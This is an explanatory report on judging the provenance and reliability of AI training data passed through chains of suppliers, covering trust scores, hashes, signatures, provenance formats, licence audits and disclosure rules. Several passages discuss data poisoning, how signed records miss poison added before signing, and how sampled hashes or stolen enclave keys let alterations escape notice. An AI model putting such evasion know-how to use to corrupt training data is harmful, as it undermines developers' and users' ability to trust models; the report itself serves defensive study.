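# Verifying the provenance and reliability of AI training data across chains of suppliers

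## What does it mean to trust data that has passed through other hands?

Training data is the text, images, code and other material from which a machine-learning model learns. A developer rarely collects all of it, and much of it comes from upstream suppliers, meaning any party that produced, altered or passed on the data before the developer received it. Many of these suppliers bought or copied the data from someone else. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what each handler did to it. When that record is incomplete, the developer knows about the earlier handlers only from what later ones say, and has to decide how far to rely on each of them.

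Researchers have studied decisions of this kind for decades, mostly outside AI. Online auctions, file-sharing networks and fleets of connected vehicles all require strangers to deal with one another, so their designers came up with trust scores, which are numbers, usually from 0 to 1, that estimate how far one can rely on a dataset or a supplier. Research on AI supply chains is newer, and most of the arithmetic for rating suppliers of AI data comes from these older fields.

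### Who supplies the data

Many chains start with a web crawl. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. Aggregators filter such crawls, combine them with other collections, and publish or sell the result. Hosts such as Hugging Face store datasets for anyone to download, usually without checking whether the contents are correct. Publishers license their archives, as the Associated Press and News Corp have done with OpenAI. Labelling firms pay people to write answers, rank a model's outputs or mark up images. *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) gives Scale AI and Toloka as examples of firms that supply datasets to the makers of large language models (LLMs). Models can also supply training data. In 2023 a Stanford group made the 52,000 training examples for its Alpaca model by prompting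 an OpenAI model.

These roles overlap, since almost every party in the middle of a chain is a customer of one firm and a supplier to the next. A fault at any point can reach the end of the chain. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in a list of risks from the software-security group OWASP, treats third-party data and models as weak points alongside ordinary software flaws.

LAION-5B is a good case to trace backwards because its makers described their method openly. LAION, a German non-profit, released the set of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs in 2022, and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on parts of it. To build the set, LAION searched Common Crawl's files for links to images and took each caption from the alt text, the short description that web authors attach to a picture for readers who cannot see it. Common Crawl had copied those links from many sites, whose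 owners had written the captions themselves or taken them from elsewhere.

LAION kept an image-text pair only if CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a caption fits a picture, scored it highly enough. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs that it never published, so LAION's filtering also depended on data that nobody outside OpenAI could inspect.

### Four properties of data

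Trusting a dataset can mean being confident of its origin, integrity or reliability, or that using it is lawful. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The simplest part of trusting data is trusting its origin, that it really comes from the claimed source. Wu and Konstantinidis (2025), in *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, a survey of scoring systems, call this authenticity and tie it closely to integrity. Integrity means that the data has not changed since a stated moment. The moment matters because data can change between being checked and being downloaded. LAION, for example, distributed links and captions and left each developer to download the pictures. If the owner of a web address replaced a picture after LAION had checked it, a developer with an exact copy of LAION's list would still receive a different picture.

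Reliability means that the data is correct and fit for its use. A wrong caption copied exactly at every step from the original web page has integrity but is not reliable. Wu and Konstantinidis divide reliability into accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness, relevance and several other measures. They stress that fitness depends on the buyer, since data good enough for market analysis may be too coarse for a medical diagnostic model. A supplier therefore cannot certify a dataset as reliable for every customer.

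Lawful use is a separate matter because it concerns what someone does with the data. If a publisher has licensed an archive for a search index but not for training, the developer has no right to train on it, even if the text is genuine, unaltered and accurate. For this reason, Wu and Konstantinidis list compliance with law and contract as a property of parties.

Ordinary computer security can protect the integrity of data without making the data reliable. Encryption and access controls keep outsiders from reading or changing data, but they do not remove harmful examples that were already there. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, mapped such measures onto AI data and found that they do not deal adequately with data poisoning, the deliberate placing of harmful examples in training data to change a model's behaviour. Sherman recommends filtering the data and advises buyers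 to "know your supplier", which means assessing the seller as well as the data.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

Trust, trustworthiness and reputation are easy to confuse when judging a supplier. Wu and Konstantinidis define trust as one party's belief about how likely another is to act as expected, even when nobody is watching. Trustworthiness is the quality that would justify that belief. Reputation is a community's collective opinion, formed from ratings, reviews and referrals. A labelling firm can be trustworthy but have hardly any reputation because few people know about its careful work. A firm can also keep a good reputation for some time after it stops deserving it.

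Trust also depends on purpose. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007), a tutorial on scoring methods for online services, treats every trust relation as applying to a particular purpose, so a score means little unless its purpose is specified. A firm that transcribes English news broadcasts well has not shown that its Swahili medical records are reliable.

Jøsang also separates the estimate of reliability from the decision to depend on it. In his example, a worn rope hangs from a third-floor window. Someone who would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill might do so in a real fire, though the rope is no stronger. Similarly, a developer that rates a supplier at 0.8 might accept its text as a small part of a huge general corpus but refuse it for a model that advises on drug doses.

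Most existing systems rate the party rather than the data. Wu and Konstantinidis compared 32 systems from vehicle networks, sensors, software agents, file sharing, healthcare, edge computing, crowdsourcing, social networks and data markets. Thirty rate only parties, though some of these check authenticity or integrity to catch parties that misbehave. The other two, one for file sharing and one for a market in health data, rate both the party and its data. None of the 32 assesses whether the data is complete, and none was built for the supply of AI training data.

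There are decent reasons to score the parties rather than the data. A buyer can look up a party's score before anything is delivered, and measuring the accuracy of a large dataset is hard when no correct version exists to compare it with. But a reputable supplier can sell a stale or partial dataset in good faith, and its score will not reveal the problem. One firm may sell hundreds of training datasets of uneven quality, so a score per party looks too coarse to use without some testing of the data itself.

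Interviews by Balayn and colleagues with 71 practitioners, in 12 organisations that build, supply or use LLM services, show how people in AI firms come to trust one another. The chains ran to more than five organisations and at least twenty individuals, too many for anyone to assess each of them properly, so people relied on indirect reasons for trust. Five product managers at customer firms were reassured when they knew that another customer already trusted the same service or its provider, or used an LLM service of any kind. Others trusted a provider's new generative features because they already trusted its older software. A product manager at one provider described colleagues who assumed that someone further along the chain would handle a problem, so it "gets kicked down the line, and is never addressed".

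The interviews also revealed many cases of reliance without trust. Thirteen employees of provider firms distrusted their employer over the ethics of its LLM services but kept working there. Some firms adopted services they doubted, either because competitors were doing so or because they saw no alternative. A supplier's list of customers is therefore poor evidence of what those customers think of it.

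Balayn and colleagues found their 71 interviewees largely through their own professional contacts, and only two worked for a supplier of data and annotations. The study therefore shows that borrowed trust occurs in AI supply chains, and how, but not how common it is among buyers of datasets. Since no customer can investigate every firm in the chain, Balayn and colleagues suggest that a customer should form a well-informed view of its direct supplier and accept "blind" trust in the distant firms that collected the training data, provided the supplier has judged those firms well. The customer then relies heavily on the supplier's judgement of other firms, which is separate from the quality of the supplier's product.

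### Good suppliers and good judges

Direct trust is trust in a party to supply sound data, while referral trust is trust in a party's judgement of other parties. Jøsang, who calls direct trust "functional trust", explains the difference with the example of finding a car mechanic. Alice asks Bob to recommend one, and he recommends Eric. She trusts Bob to know a good mechanic and to give his honest opinion, but she need not believe that Bob could repair a car himself. Bob trusts Eric to do the repair. If Alice then trusts Eric, her trust is second-hand, because she has never seen his work.

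Jøsang adds that trust passes from one person to another only under certain conditions, mainly that the purpose stays the same. If Alice trusts Bob to look after her child, and Bob trusts Eric with his car, it doesn't follow that Alice should trust Eric with either.

In a data supply chain, it is easy to confuse trust in a firm's own data with trust in its judgment of other firms' data, because the same firm often supplies both. A vendor that delivers clean transcripts has shown that it can recruit and supervise transcribers. To judge an outside aggregator, it would need access to the aggregator's raw material, the skill to test it, and a willingness to report bad news about a firm whose data it may be reselling at a profit. Its delivery record is not evidence of any of these. Conversely, an auditor may be an excellent judge of datasets without ever having produced one. A developer that gives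 a vendor's recommendations extra weight because the vendor's own data is good is guessing, and the guess is least reliable when the vendor has a financial stake in the answer.

### A first score from a track record

The natural evidence for direct trust is a supplier's past deliveries. If a developer has bought and checked 20 batches from a supplier and found 18 good, the raw success rate is 0.9. Raw rates are unreliable for short records, though, because a newcomer with a single good batch would score a perfect 1.

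Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a remedy for online marketplaces that carries over easily to batches of data:

score = (good + 1) / (all + 2)

The rule assumes that, before any deliveries, every underlying success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *r* good and *s* bad batches, the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion, with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1. The score is the mean of that curve, (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2). In effect, every supplier starts with one imaginary good batch and one imaginary bad one.

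A supplier with no record scores 1/2. One good batch out of one gives 2/3, and 18 out of 20 give 19/22, or 0.86. With 180 out of 200, the score rises to 0.90, close to the raw rate, because the two imaginary batches included in the score now have little effect. The estimate also becomes less uncertain, as its standard deviation falls from about 0.07 at 20 batches to about 0.02 at 200. A developer that keeps only the score loses this information about uncertainty.

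Jøsang and Ismail allow partial verdicts, so a half-sound batch can count as 0.5 good and 0.5 bad. They also give old evidence less weight by multiplying the running totals by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.9, a supplier scores 0.73 if it delivered 18 good batches and then two bad ones, and 0.88 if the two bad ones came first. Without this factor, it scores 0.86 in both cases, which is hard to defend if suppliers change their staff, sources or owners.

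The arithmetic is sound, but the count of good batches is only as accurate as the developer's checks. If four of the 20 batches were bad and the developer noticed only two, it would compute a score of 0.86 instead of 17/22, or 0.77. Poisoned data is designed to escape notice, so the score will tend to be too high in the cases where an error does the most harm.

The same formula can be used for referral trust when applied to a supplier's record of recommendations. If a labelling firm has vouched for ten outside datasets and six proved sound, its referral score is 7/12, or 0.58, regardless of the score for its own deliveries.

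### A small supply chain

Using one example throughout lets us compare methods for longer chains. Crawl operator C copies web pages and supplies them to aggregator A. The aggregator filters and merges the material, then sells it to two vendors, V and W, which both sell to the developer.

| Party | Role | Gets data from | Chance that it passes on sound data |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Crawl operator | The open web | 0.9 |
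| A | Aggregator | C | 0.8 |
| V | Vendor | A | 0.95 |
| W | Vendor | A | 0.9 |

Each number describes only the party's own step, so A's 0.8 does not include C's failures. The beta rule could produce any of them. For example, seven good batches out of eight would give A its 0.8, and 18 out of 18 would give V its 0.95. All four are scores for direct trust, so they don't measure how well V and W judge A, or how well A judges C. The developer deals only with V and W, so it can build a record for those two from its own purchases, but it has to get its figures for A and C from somebody else.

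## What can a provenance record prove?

Much of what the developer learns about A and C may come from a provenance record that V or W sends with the data. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general vocabulary for such records, *PROV-DM* (2013). It describes a thing's history in terms of entities, activities and agents. Entities are items such as files and datasets, activities are the processes that use and produce them, and agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible. For example, aggregator A is an agent that ran a filter (an activity), which used C's crawl (an entity) and generated A's dataset (another entity).

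Anyone can write that about any dataset, and the vocabulary provides no way to check whether it is true. Engineers therefore add cryptography in layers. To see what each layer does, suppose C delivers a batch of four files.

### Building the record

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 value. C computes the hashes h1 to h4 and sends them with the files, and A recomputes them on arrival. If a value differs, the file has changed since C hashed it.

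A can therefore detect accidental damage. It can also detect a swapped file if the hashes reached it by a separate route, since someone who can replace a file on a server can usually replace the hash stored next to it. C also has to hash the data itself. A hash of LAION's list of links, for example, stays correct when the pictures behind the links change. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), which defines a widely used way of describing datasets, advises publishers to leave hashes off files they expect to update. Buyers then have no integrity check on the newest data, which people have had the least time to inspect.

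Large datasets have too many files for anyone to compare long lists of hashes by hand. Ralph Merkle's solution, from 1979, was to combine the hashes in pairs until one is left:

h12 = H(h1, h2)
h34 = H(h3, h4)
root = H(h12, h34)

Altering, adding, removing or reordering files changes the root, so this one value commits C to the whole batch. To prove that file 3 is in the batch, C sends the file with h4 and h12. The recipient hashes file 3, combines the hash with h4, then combines h12 with that result and compares the final value with the root. These proofs stay short, needing 20 hashes for a million files and 33 for the 5.85 billion pairs of LAION-5B.

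With a Merkle tree, V could resell a tenth of A's files unchanged and prove that each came from A's batch. The proofs would be just as valid if V had picked the worst tenth. An ordinary tree also doesn't help prove that a file is absent. If C sorts the files by hash, it can prove absence by showing the two adjacent hashes that the missing one would fall between, but this wouldn't detect a copy with one extra space, because the copy would have a different hash.

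Suppliers must also decide how finely to hash. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a white paper on Google's practice, left open whether to record only a dataset's address or to encode every record in a structure like this one. Encoding every record would let a developer check whether a particular example went into training, but it takes more storage and effort. For petabyte-scale datasets, *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues) suggests signing the hashes of only a sample of the data. This is good enough for finding a failing disk, but it gives poor protection against an attacker who needs only a few changes. If the sample covers 1% of the blocks, someone who alters ten blocks without knowing which are in it has about a 90% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) of escaping notice.

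Next, C adds a digital signature. It keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It signs the root with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. An intruder who replaces the files and recomputes every hash still can't sign the new root. C also can't easily deny that it issued the batch.

A signature proves only that someone used a particular key. The key may be stolen, or may never have belonged to the company named. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, connects keys with names using X.509 certificates (C2PA, 2025), the same kind that web browsers use to identify sites. The buyer must then trust the authority that issued the certificate.

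Signing also helps only if people do it. The model host Hugging Face lets uploaders sign models with their own keys, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few do, probably because managing keys is tedious. They recommend Sigstore, a free service that supports keys expiring shortly after signing, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

So far C has described only its own batch. To link the steps, A signs a statement that contains C's root, the hash of the filtering program, the settings, the time and the root of A's output. V signs a similar statement with A's root as its input. Each is an attestation, a signed statement about data or the process that produced it. The developer can follow the roots from V back to C and check every signature, so V can no longer claim to have received a batch that A never issued. If C later discovers a fault in its crawl, the developer can find every dataset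 that declares the crawl as an ancestor.

V can still lie about what it did with A's batch. It could copy A's genuine root into its statement and sell something else, or mix in cheap text from an undeclared source. When the step is a fixed program and the developer can get the input, the developer can rerun the program and compare roots. This check doesn't work for human labelling and rarely works for text sampled from a model. W3C acknowledges the gap with the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced a picture, but the picture doesn't derive from that paint. Under PROV, whoever writes the record decides what derives from what.

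A company can detect or block undeclared inputs on its own machines, but a buyer can't do this on a supplier's machines. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a sandbox in which each job declares its inputs and outputs and can't access anything else. They call this the ideal, but it requires every team in the company to work that way. The alternatives are to log reads and writes in the software that loads data, which misses any access that bypasses that software, or to mine low-level file logs, which are hard to match to particular datasets.

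Finally, A enters its statement in an append-only log run by someone else. The operator keeps all entries in a Merkle tree, publishes a signed root at intervals, and can prove that each new tree contains the whole of the previous one. Sigstore runs public logs like this. A can't backdate an entry or replace one undetected. If buyers accept only logged statements, A also can't give an auditor one version and V another without making both public. A dishonest operator might show different trees to different customers, so customers or outside observers need to compare roots. Logging doesn't reveal batches that A never entered or show that an entry is true.

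### A valid record of bad data

Suppose A skips its filter one week to save money but signs the usual statement that the filter ran. V and W don't know this and add honest statements of their own. Every hash matches, every signature is valid and the log contains every entry. The developer can prove that A claimed to have filtered the data, but the claim is false. The later signatures add no evidence for it, because V and W signed only for their own steps.

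The developer initially put the chance that A passes on sound data at 0.8. By Bayes' rule, a valid record should raise that figure only if sound batches are more likely than unsound ones to come with valid records. When the fault happens before A signs, both kinds of batch have valid records, so the figure stays at 0.8.

The signature gives the developer good evidence that the batch came from A, and therefore that 0.8 is the right figure to use. If the batch proves bad, the developer also knows whose score to lower. This seems to me the main value of signatures for rating suppliers, since a track record is of little use if nobody can tell who delivered what.

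Signed records can protect against data poisoning only when the poison is added after signing. If an attacker edits a web page before C copies it, C will correctly hash and sign the poisoned page. This limit applies both to the signed hashes that Safronov and colleagues present as a way to detect poisoning and to the signed records that C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* offers as protection against it. Safronov and colleagues do warn that "trusted" in their system does not mean secure, and that they assume dataset providers and signing authorities are honest.

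### What the main formats hold

Suppliers need an agreed format for these statements, and several are available. One is Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files, structure, creator and licence in a form that training software can load directly. Version 1.1 recommends PROV terms for provenance. A publisher can attach these terms to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value, for example to name the annotator behind each label. The publisher can also state conditions of use, such as non-commercial medical research only, in a form that software can check.

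MLCommons (2026) advertised "complete data lineage" when it announced the new version, but the specification does not require the provenance terms. Hashes are also optional, though MLCommons strongly recommends them for versioned datasets. The specification's opening example has 32-character values in the field for SHA-256 hashes, which should have 64 characters, so software that checked them would reject the files.

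C2PA designed its Content Credentials (specified in C2PA 2026) for photographs and video. Each file gets a signed manifest containing the file's hash, claims about how it was made, and a list of "ingredients", the earlier files that went into it. The manifest can be embedded in a photograph but not in an ordinary dataset file, so C2PA recommends putting a dataset's manifest in a separate "sidecar" file that points to the data. If someone copies the dataset without the sidecar, the copy has no manifest.

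The publisher of a dataset with many files lists each file's address and hash in a manifest. The training, test and evaluation portions can have their own manifests, because an attacker could harm a model by changing how the data is divided or the order in which the model sees it. In late 2025, C2PA launched a conformance programme, which it says helps ensure that products displaying the credentials handle them accurately. This is different from checking that a supplier's claims are true.

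Software engineers use in-toto, an open-source framework whose attestations pair a file's hash with a signed claim about it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which grew out of Google's internal controls, defines a claim of this kind that records who ran a software build, on what platform, from which inputs and with what settings. Its levels set increasingly strict conditions for making this record. The lowest build level only requires a record to exist, while the highest requires the build service to sign it with a key that the people running the job can't access. If A used such a service for filtering, its staff could no longer write the record by hand.

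Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that transforming a dataset is much like building software, so the same format should fit. But SLSA's own tracks cover software, and the one added in version 1.2 covers writing and reviewing source code (SLSA, 2025), so data suppliers have to adapt the scheme themselves. SLSA also recommends a format for verification summaries, in which a verifier states that it has checked an item against a policy. A buyer who accepts the summary without repeating the check places referral trust in the verifier.

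The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, wrote a provenance standard for company data in general, including data used in AI. OASIS (2025), a standards organisation, announced a committee to develop it further, with Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat among the supporters. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists eight areas the standard covers: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. The baseline fields include the issuer, the licence and the places where firms processed and stored the data. Such a record helps more with lawful use than a list of hashes would, but its entries are the supplier's own declarations. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a public review that closed on 12 June 2026, and OASIS does not appear to have approved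 a final version since.

| Format | Publisher | Newest version | Does the format include signatures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV-DM | W3C | Recommendation of April 2013 | No |
| Croissant | MLCommons | 1.1, January 2026 | No |
| Content Credentials | C2PA | 2.3, January 2026 | Yes |
| SLSA | SLSA | 1.2, November 2025 | Yes, from the second build level |
| Data Provenance Metadata | OASIS | 1.0, draft of May 2026 | Not among the baseline fields |

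A bill of materials lists what went into a finished product. The two main software formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now describe datasets. Safronov and colleagues compared them and found that an SPDX file can give a dataset's name, licence and hash, while CycloneDX treats a dataset as a component of type "data" with hashes and external references. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has a dataset profile with fields for the collection process, preprocessing and known bias, so their complaint that SPDX has no structure designed for datasets is unfair to that version. Their stronger complaint is that neither format ties a dataset to the model trained on it in a way that a buyer can verify.

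The proposed Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM) gives each training dataset a signed hash, a source address, an access time and a licence. It also links groups of datasets to the training configuration and the resulting model. Its developers have published software for it, but their evidence is a comparison of features rather than a trial with real suppliers.

### Credentials and trusted hardware

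A buyer who doubts A's word can look for a verifiable credential from someone else. This is a signed set of claims that an issuer makes about a subject. The holder stores it and shows it to anyone who asks. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to datasets. In its example, an imaginary university issues a credential with two claims: the hash of the data, and "Data Ethically Sourced: YES". The buyer can check the hash by computing it from the file, but has to trust the university that the data was ethically sourced.

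The AI Scrutineer is a prototype for people who use a model without knowing much about how it was made. The model's publisher issues a signed credential, a bill of materials that names the model's datasets and contributors. A web page fetches the credential and displays a green tick if the signature is valid and the publisher has not revoked it. Datasets can also have their own credentials. If a university discovers that its dataset is biased, it can revoke the dataset's credential, and the web page can warn users of every model that lists the dataset, even if the model's publisher updates nothing.

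Revocation is an advantage over a signature that stays valid forever, but it works only if the issuer notices the problem and acts on it. The prototype ran on a demonstration model with partly simulated information, and Barclay and colleagues left user tests for later. I worry that users could easily take the green tick as approval of the data.

Barclay and colleagues say that the buyer must trust the issuer. In the example supply chain, an auditor could issue a credential for A's dataset, and the developer would then rely on the auditor instead of A. The developer would also rely on whatever connects the auditor's name to its key. One option in the paper is to publish the key on the issuer's website, but then anyone who took over the site could issue credentials in the issuer's name.

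Trusted hardware addresses a different weakness, which is that A can misdescribe its own processing, for example by claiming to have run a filter that it skipped. Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. The processor hashes the program that A loads there and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If A runs its filter inside the enclave, and the program reports the hashes of its input and output, A can prove that this filter turned C's batch into A's dataset.

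The developer now has to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip well and protected its keys. Someone also has to read the filter's code, because the hardware will attest to any filter, good or useless. C's data may also have been bad before it arrived. A itself is the hardest party to defend against, because the machine is in its building. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel systems using cheap equipment attached to the memory. With such a key, A could forge the proof.

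Hardware attestation for data suppliers is still mostly an idea borrowed from other uses. Chaudhuri and colleagues considered enclaves for model evaluations, so that nobody could tamper with the reported scores. C2PA lets a publisher attach an attestation about the software and devices that produced a model. Neither source reports a trial in which a supplier filtered or labelled training data with hardware attestation.

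### Where the link to the source breaks

Even an honest supplier can lose the connection between its output and its sources. Filtering weakens this connection least. If A only drops files, the files it keeps have the same hashes, so A can prove that each was in C's batch. If A also strips out menus or corrects spelling, every edited file has a new hash, and only A's statement connects it to the original. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend treating the result of each transformation as a new dataset, with its own provenance document that links to the old one. They were also considering Croissant as a standard layout, so that the same data would always give the same hash. This would help when a supplier changes the file format, but not when it changes the content.

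Merged data is hard to trace when the supplier records sources only for the dataset as a whole. Suppose A combines C's crawl with two other collections, shuffles the result and lists all three as inputs. A developer who finds a harmful page then can't tell which of the three it came from, unless A has kept a source label on every record. If V and W, further down the chain, each clean and reformat A's data differently, their files may have no hashes in common, and the developer could mistake two versions of one dataset for two independent datasets.

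When a supplier removes duplicates, it has to decide which sources to record for the copy it keeps. Suppose the same article appears in C's crawl and in an archive that A has licensed from a publisher, and A keeps one copy. If A records only the crawl as the source, the developer has no evidence of the licence. If A records only the archive, the developer won't find the article when checking a later warning about pages from C's crawl. A could list every source for each record it keeps, which would take more storage. That works for exact copies, but when two versions differ slightly, listing both as sources of the one A keeps is only partly accurate.

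The link is weakest when a model generates the data. The hash of a generated answer has no relation to the hashes of the texts the model learned from. A supplier can record the model, its version, the prompt and the settings, and C2PA has a label for data produced by a trained model. If the model has its own provenance record, the developer can also identify the datasets used to train it. But that record only lists everything the model learned from, possibly billions of documents, without showing which of them shaped a particular answer. The Alpaca examples came from an OpenAI model with unpublished training data, so they can be traced no further than the model's name.

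## How complete are the records, and who must keep them?

In 2023, researchers carried out the first large-scale check of dataset licences and found that the main hosting sites showed no licence for about 70% of the popular datasets they examined, even though a licence is one of the easiest facts to record about a dataset. Later studies found large gaps in other parts of the record, such as which datasets a model learned from and which older datasets went into a new one.

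### Missing and wrong licences

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 44 collections containing 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general language model into, for example, a helpful assistant. Experts picked the collections because they were widely used, so the results may make the field as a whole look better than it is.

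For each dataset, annotators gathered the licences reported on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, an index of research. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. If they found several, they applied the strictest terms.

In this search, the annotators found a licence for 894 (69%) of the 1,289 datasets for which Hugging Face showed none. They found no licence anywhere for 31% of all the datasets.

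A wrong licence can do more harm than a missing one. A cautious developer will avoid a dataset with no licence, but has no reason to avoid one that a host wrongly labels as free for commercial use. By the annotators' reading, 432 of the datasets were restricted to non-commercial or academic use. The three sites described those 432 as follows:

| Site | Commercial use allowed | No licence shown | Restricted |
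|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 58 | 374 | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 122 | 217 | 93 |
| Papers with Code | 7 | 256 | 169 |

Mahari and colleagues suggest that contributors often mistook a licence for code for a licence for data. They also give a broader error rate, with Hugging Face too permissive for 27% of all 1,858 datasets, but that includes restricted datasets for which the site showed no licence. They counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its outputs to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. It is disputed whether those terms bind people who only download data that someone else generated with OpenAI's models.

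Even a correctly copied licence is only the creator's claim. Someone who compiled a dataset from other people's web pages may not have had the right to license it, and the audit did not try to determine whether they did. The original sources were even harder to identify. Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to find them, and 7% of the datasets drew on web pages that the creators never identified.

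Licensing was already improving by the time of the audit. Between 50% and 80% of the datasets released before 2022 had no licence, compared with 12% of those from 2023.

### Dataset cards and bills of materials

Hosts also ask uploaders to describe a dataset on a page called a dataset card. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked datasets from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and UCI against a list of facts that good documentation should contain. Very few datasets had documentation with more than half of those facts. The 25 from Hugging Face had the most complete documentation on average. The sample is old, since nobody had updated any of the OpenML or UCI datasets after the start of 2021.

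*AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that popular datasets tended to have more complete cards, while those with crowdsourced labels tended to have less complete ones (a rank correlation of −0.384). That is unfortunate for buyers, because knowing how labellers were recruited and checked matters more when many strangers have labelled the data.

Models are often just as poorly documented. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined bills of materials generated for about 98,000 Hugging Face models and found that only 39% contained any information about datasets. The share was 65% for models that cited a paper and 35% for the rest, so an academic publication seems to be a fair sign of better records. These figures measure only whether an entry exists, so an entry that names the wrong dataset would still count.

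*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) automatically infers missing details about language models from the family trees and configuration files of models on Hugging Face. An inferred entry may be useful for searching a catalogue, but a developer rating a supplier should treat it as a guess, because the supplier never stated it and can't be held to it.

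### Datasets made from other datasets

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent attempt to trace datasets back to their sources. They started with 83 influential text datasets for post-training, which covers fine-tuning and the other steps after a model's initial training. LLM agents read each dataset's Hugging Face page and any linked papers, blogs and code repositories, listed the datasets that had gone into it, and then did the same for every source they found. People checked the extractions that the agents had low confidence in.

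The 83 datasets led to a network of 430 datasets with 971 links between them. Mathematics datasets had the longest ancestries because their makers tend to rewrite and extend the same few collections repeatedly.

Poor records of these links led to redundant data. One dataset, open-instruct-v1, included both a collection and a larger one that already contained it, so 46% of its examples were redundant. Seventeen of the 83 datasets had redundancy above 1%.

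Test questions also passed from one dataset to another. Omni-MATH is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for measuring a model's ability, and a model trained on them will score misleadingly well. The dataset Caco-1.3M took in 38% of Omni-MATH's problems indirectly, through two upstream datasets that included the benchmark. Across five benchmarks, Li and colleagues found this kind of contamination in 19 datasets.

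This method can recover a link only if somebody wrote it down. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't find sources that creators forgot to mention or chose to hide. In the network, a dataset with undisclosed sources looks the same as one made from scratch. About 68% of the general-purpose datasets have no traced ancestors, and nobody can tell from the network alone how many of them are original. Some have none because the tracing stopped at datasets released before 2020.

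The audits suggest that a developer with time and legal help can recover much of the missing information about a popular public dataset. Private data of the kind V and W sell may have no papers or public pages to search, so the developer depends on what the suppliers are willing or obliged to disclose.

### What the rules require

Few of the current rules oblige anyone to identify suppliers further up the chain.

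| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Covers earlier suppliers? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: public summary of training content | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Rarely by name | The EU's AI Office, in outline |
| EU AI Act: data governance for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Must address the data's origin | Mostly the developer |
| California's AB 2013 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Only as sources or owners of datasets | The law names nobody |
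| CISA and partners: AI data security (2025) | Voluntary | Recommends tracking provenance | Nobody |
| G7: bills of materials for AI (2026) | Voluntary | No duty to list them | Nobody |

The EU requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on its market, including a free and open-source one, to publish a summary of the model's training content. This is the most detailed disclosure requirement now in force. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for a given type of content, such as text or images. For pages they scraped themselves, developers must list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized firms can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

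The template requires much less detail about private data. A developer that licensed an archive from its copyright holders need only say that it has such licences and what types of content they cover. It must name other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known; otherwise, a general description is enough.

The developer in the example supply chain can fill in this template without naming any of the four suppliers, as long as its purchases from V and W are not public knowledge. It can describe the data as, for instance, English web text containing copyrighted material. It also doesn't have to list the sites that C crawled, because the domain list covers only scraping by the developer or on its behalf. For synthetic data, however, developers must name any general-purpose model on the market that generated it and link to that model's summary if one exists.

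The Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, so it does little for a buyer who wants to rate suppliers. Model providers have to report the total amount of data only in three very broad ranges, and they don't have to report the share that came from each source.

The AI Office, which enforces these rules, can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether individual works were used in training. It can also act on complaints and on alerts from a scientific panel, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A false description of a private dataset could therefore go unnoticed unless an insider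 or a competitor reports it.

Compliance has been patchy. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions, while Hugging Face had published detailed ones. In late August the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and may leave gaps if they explain why they can't obtain the information.

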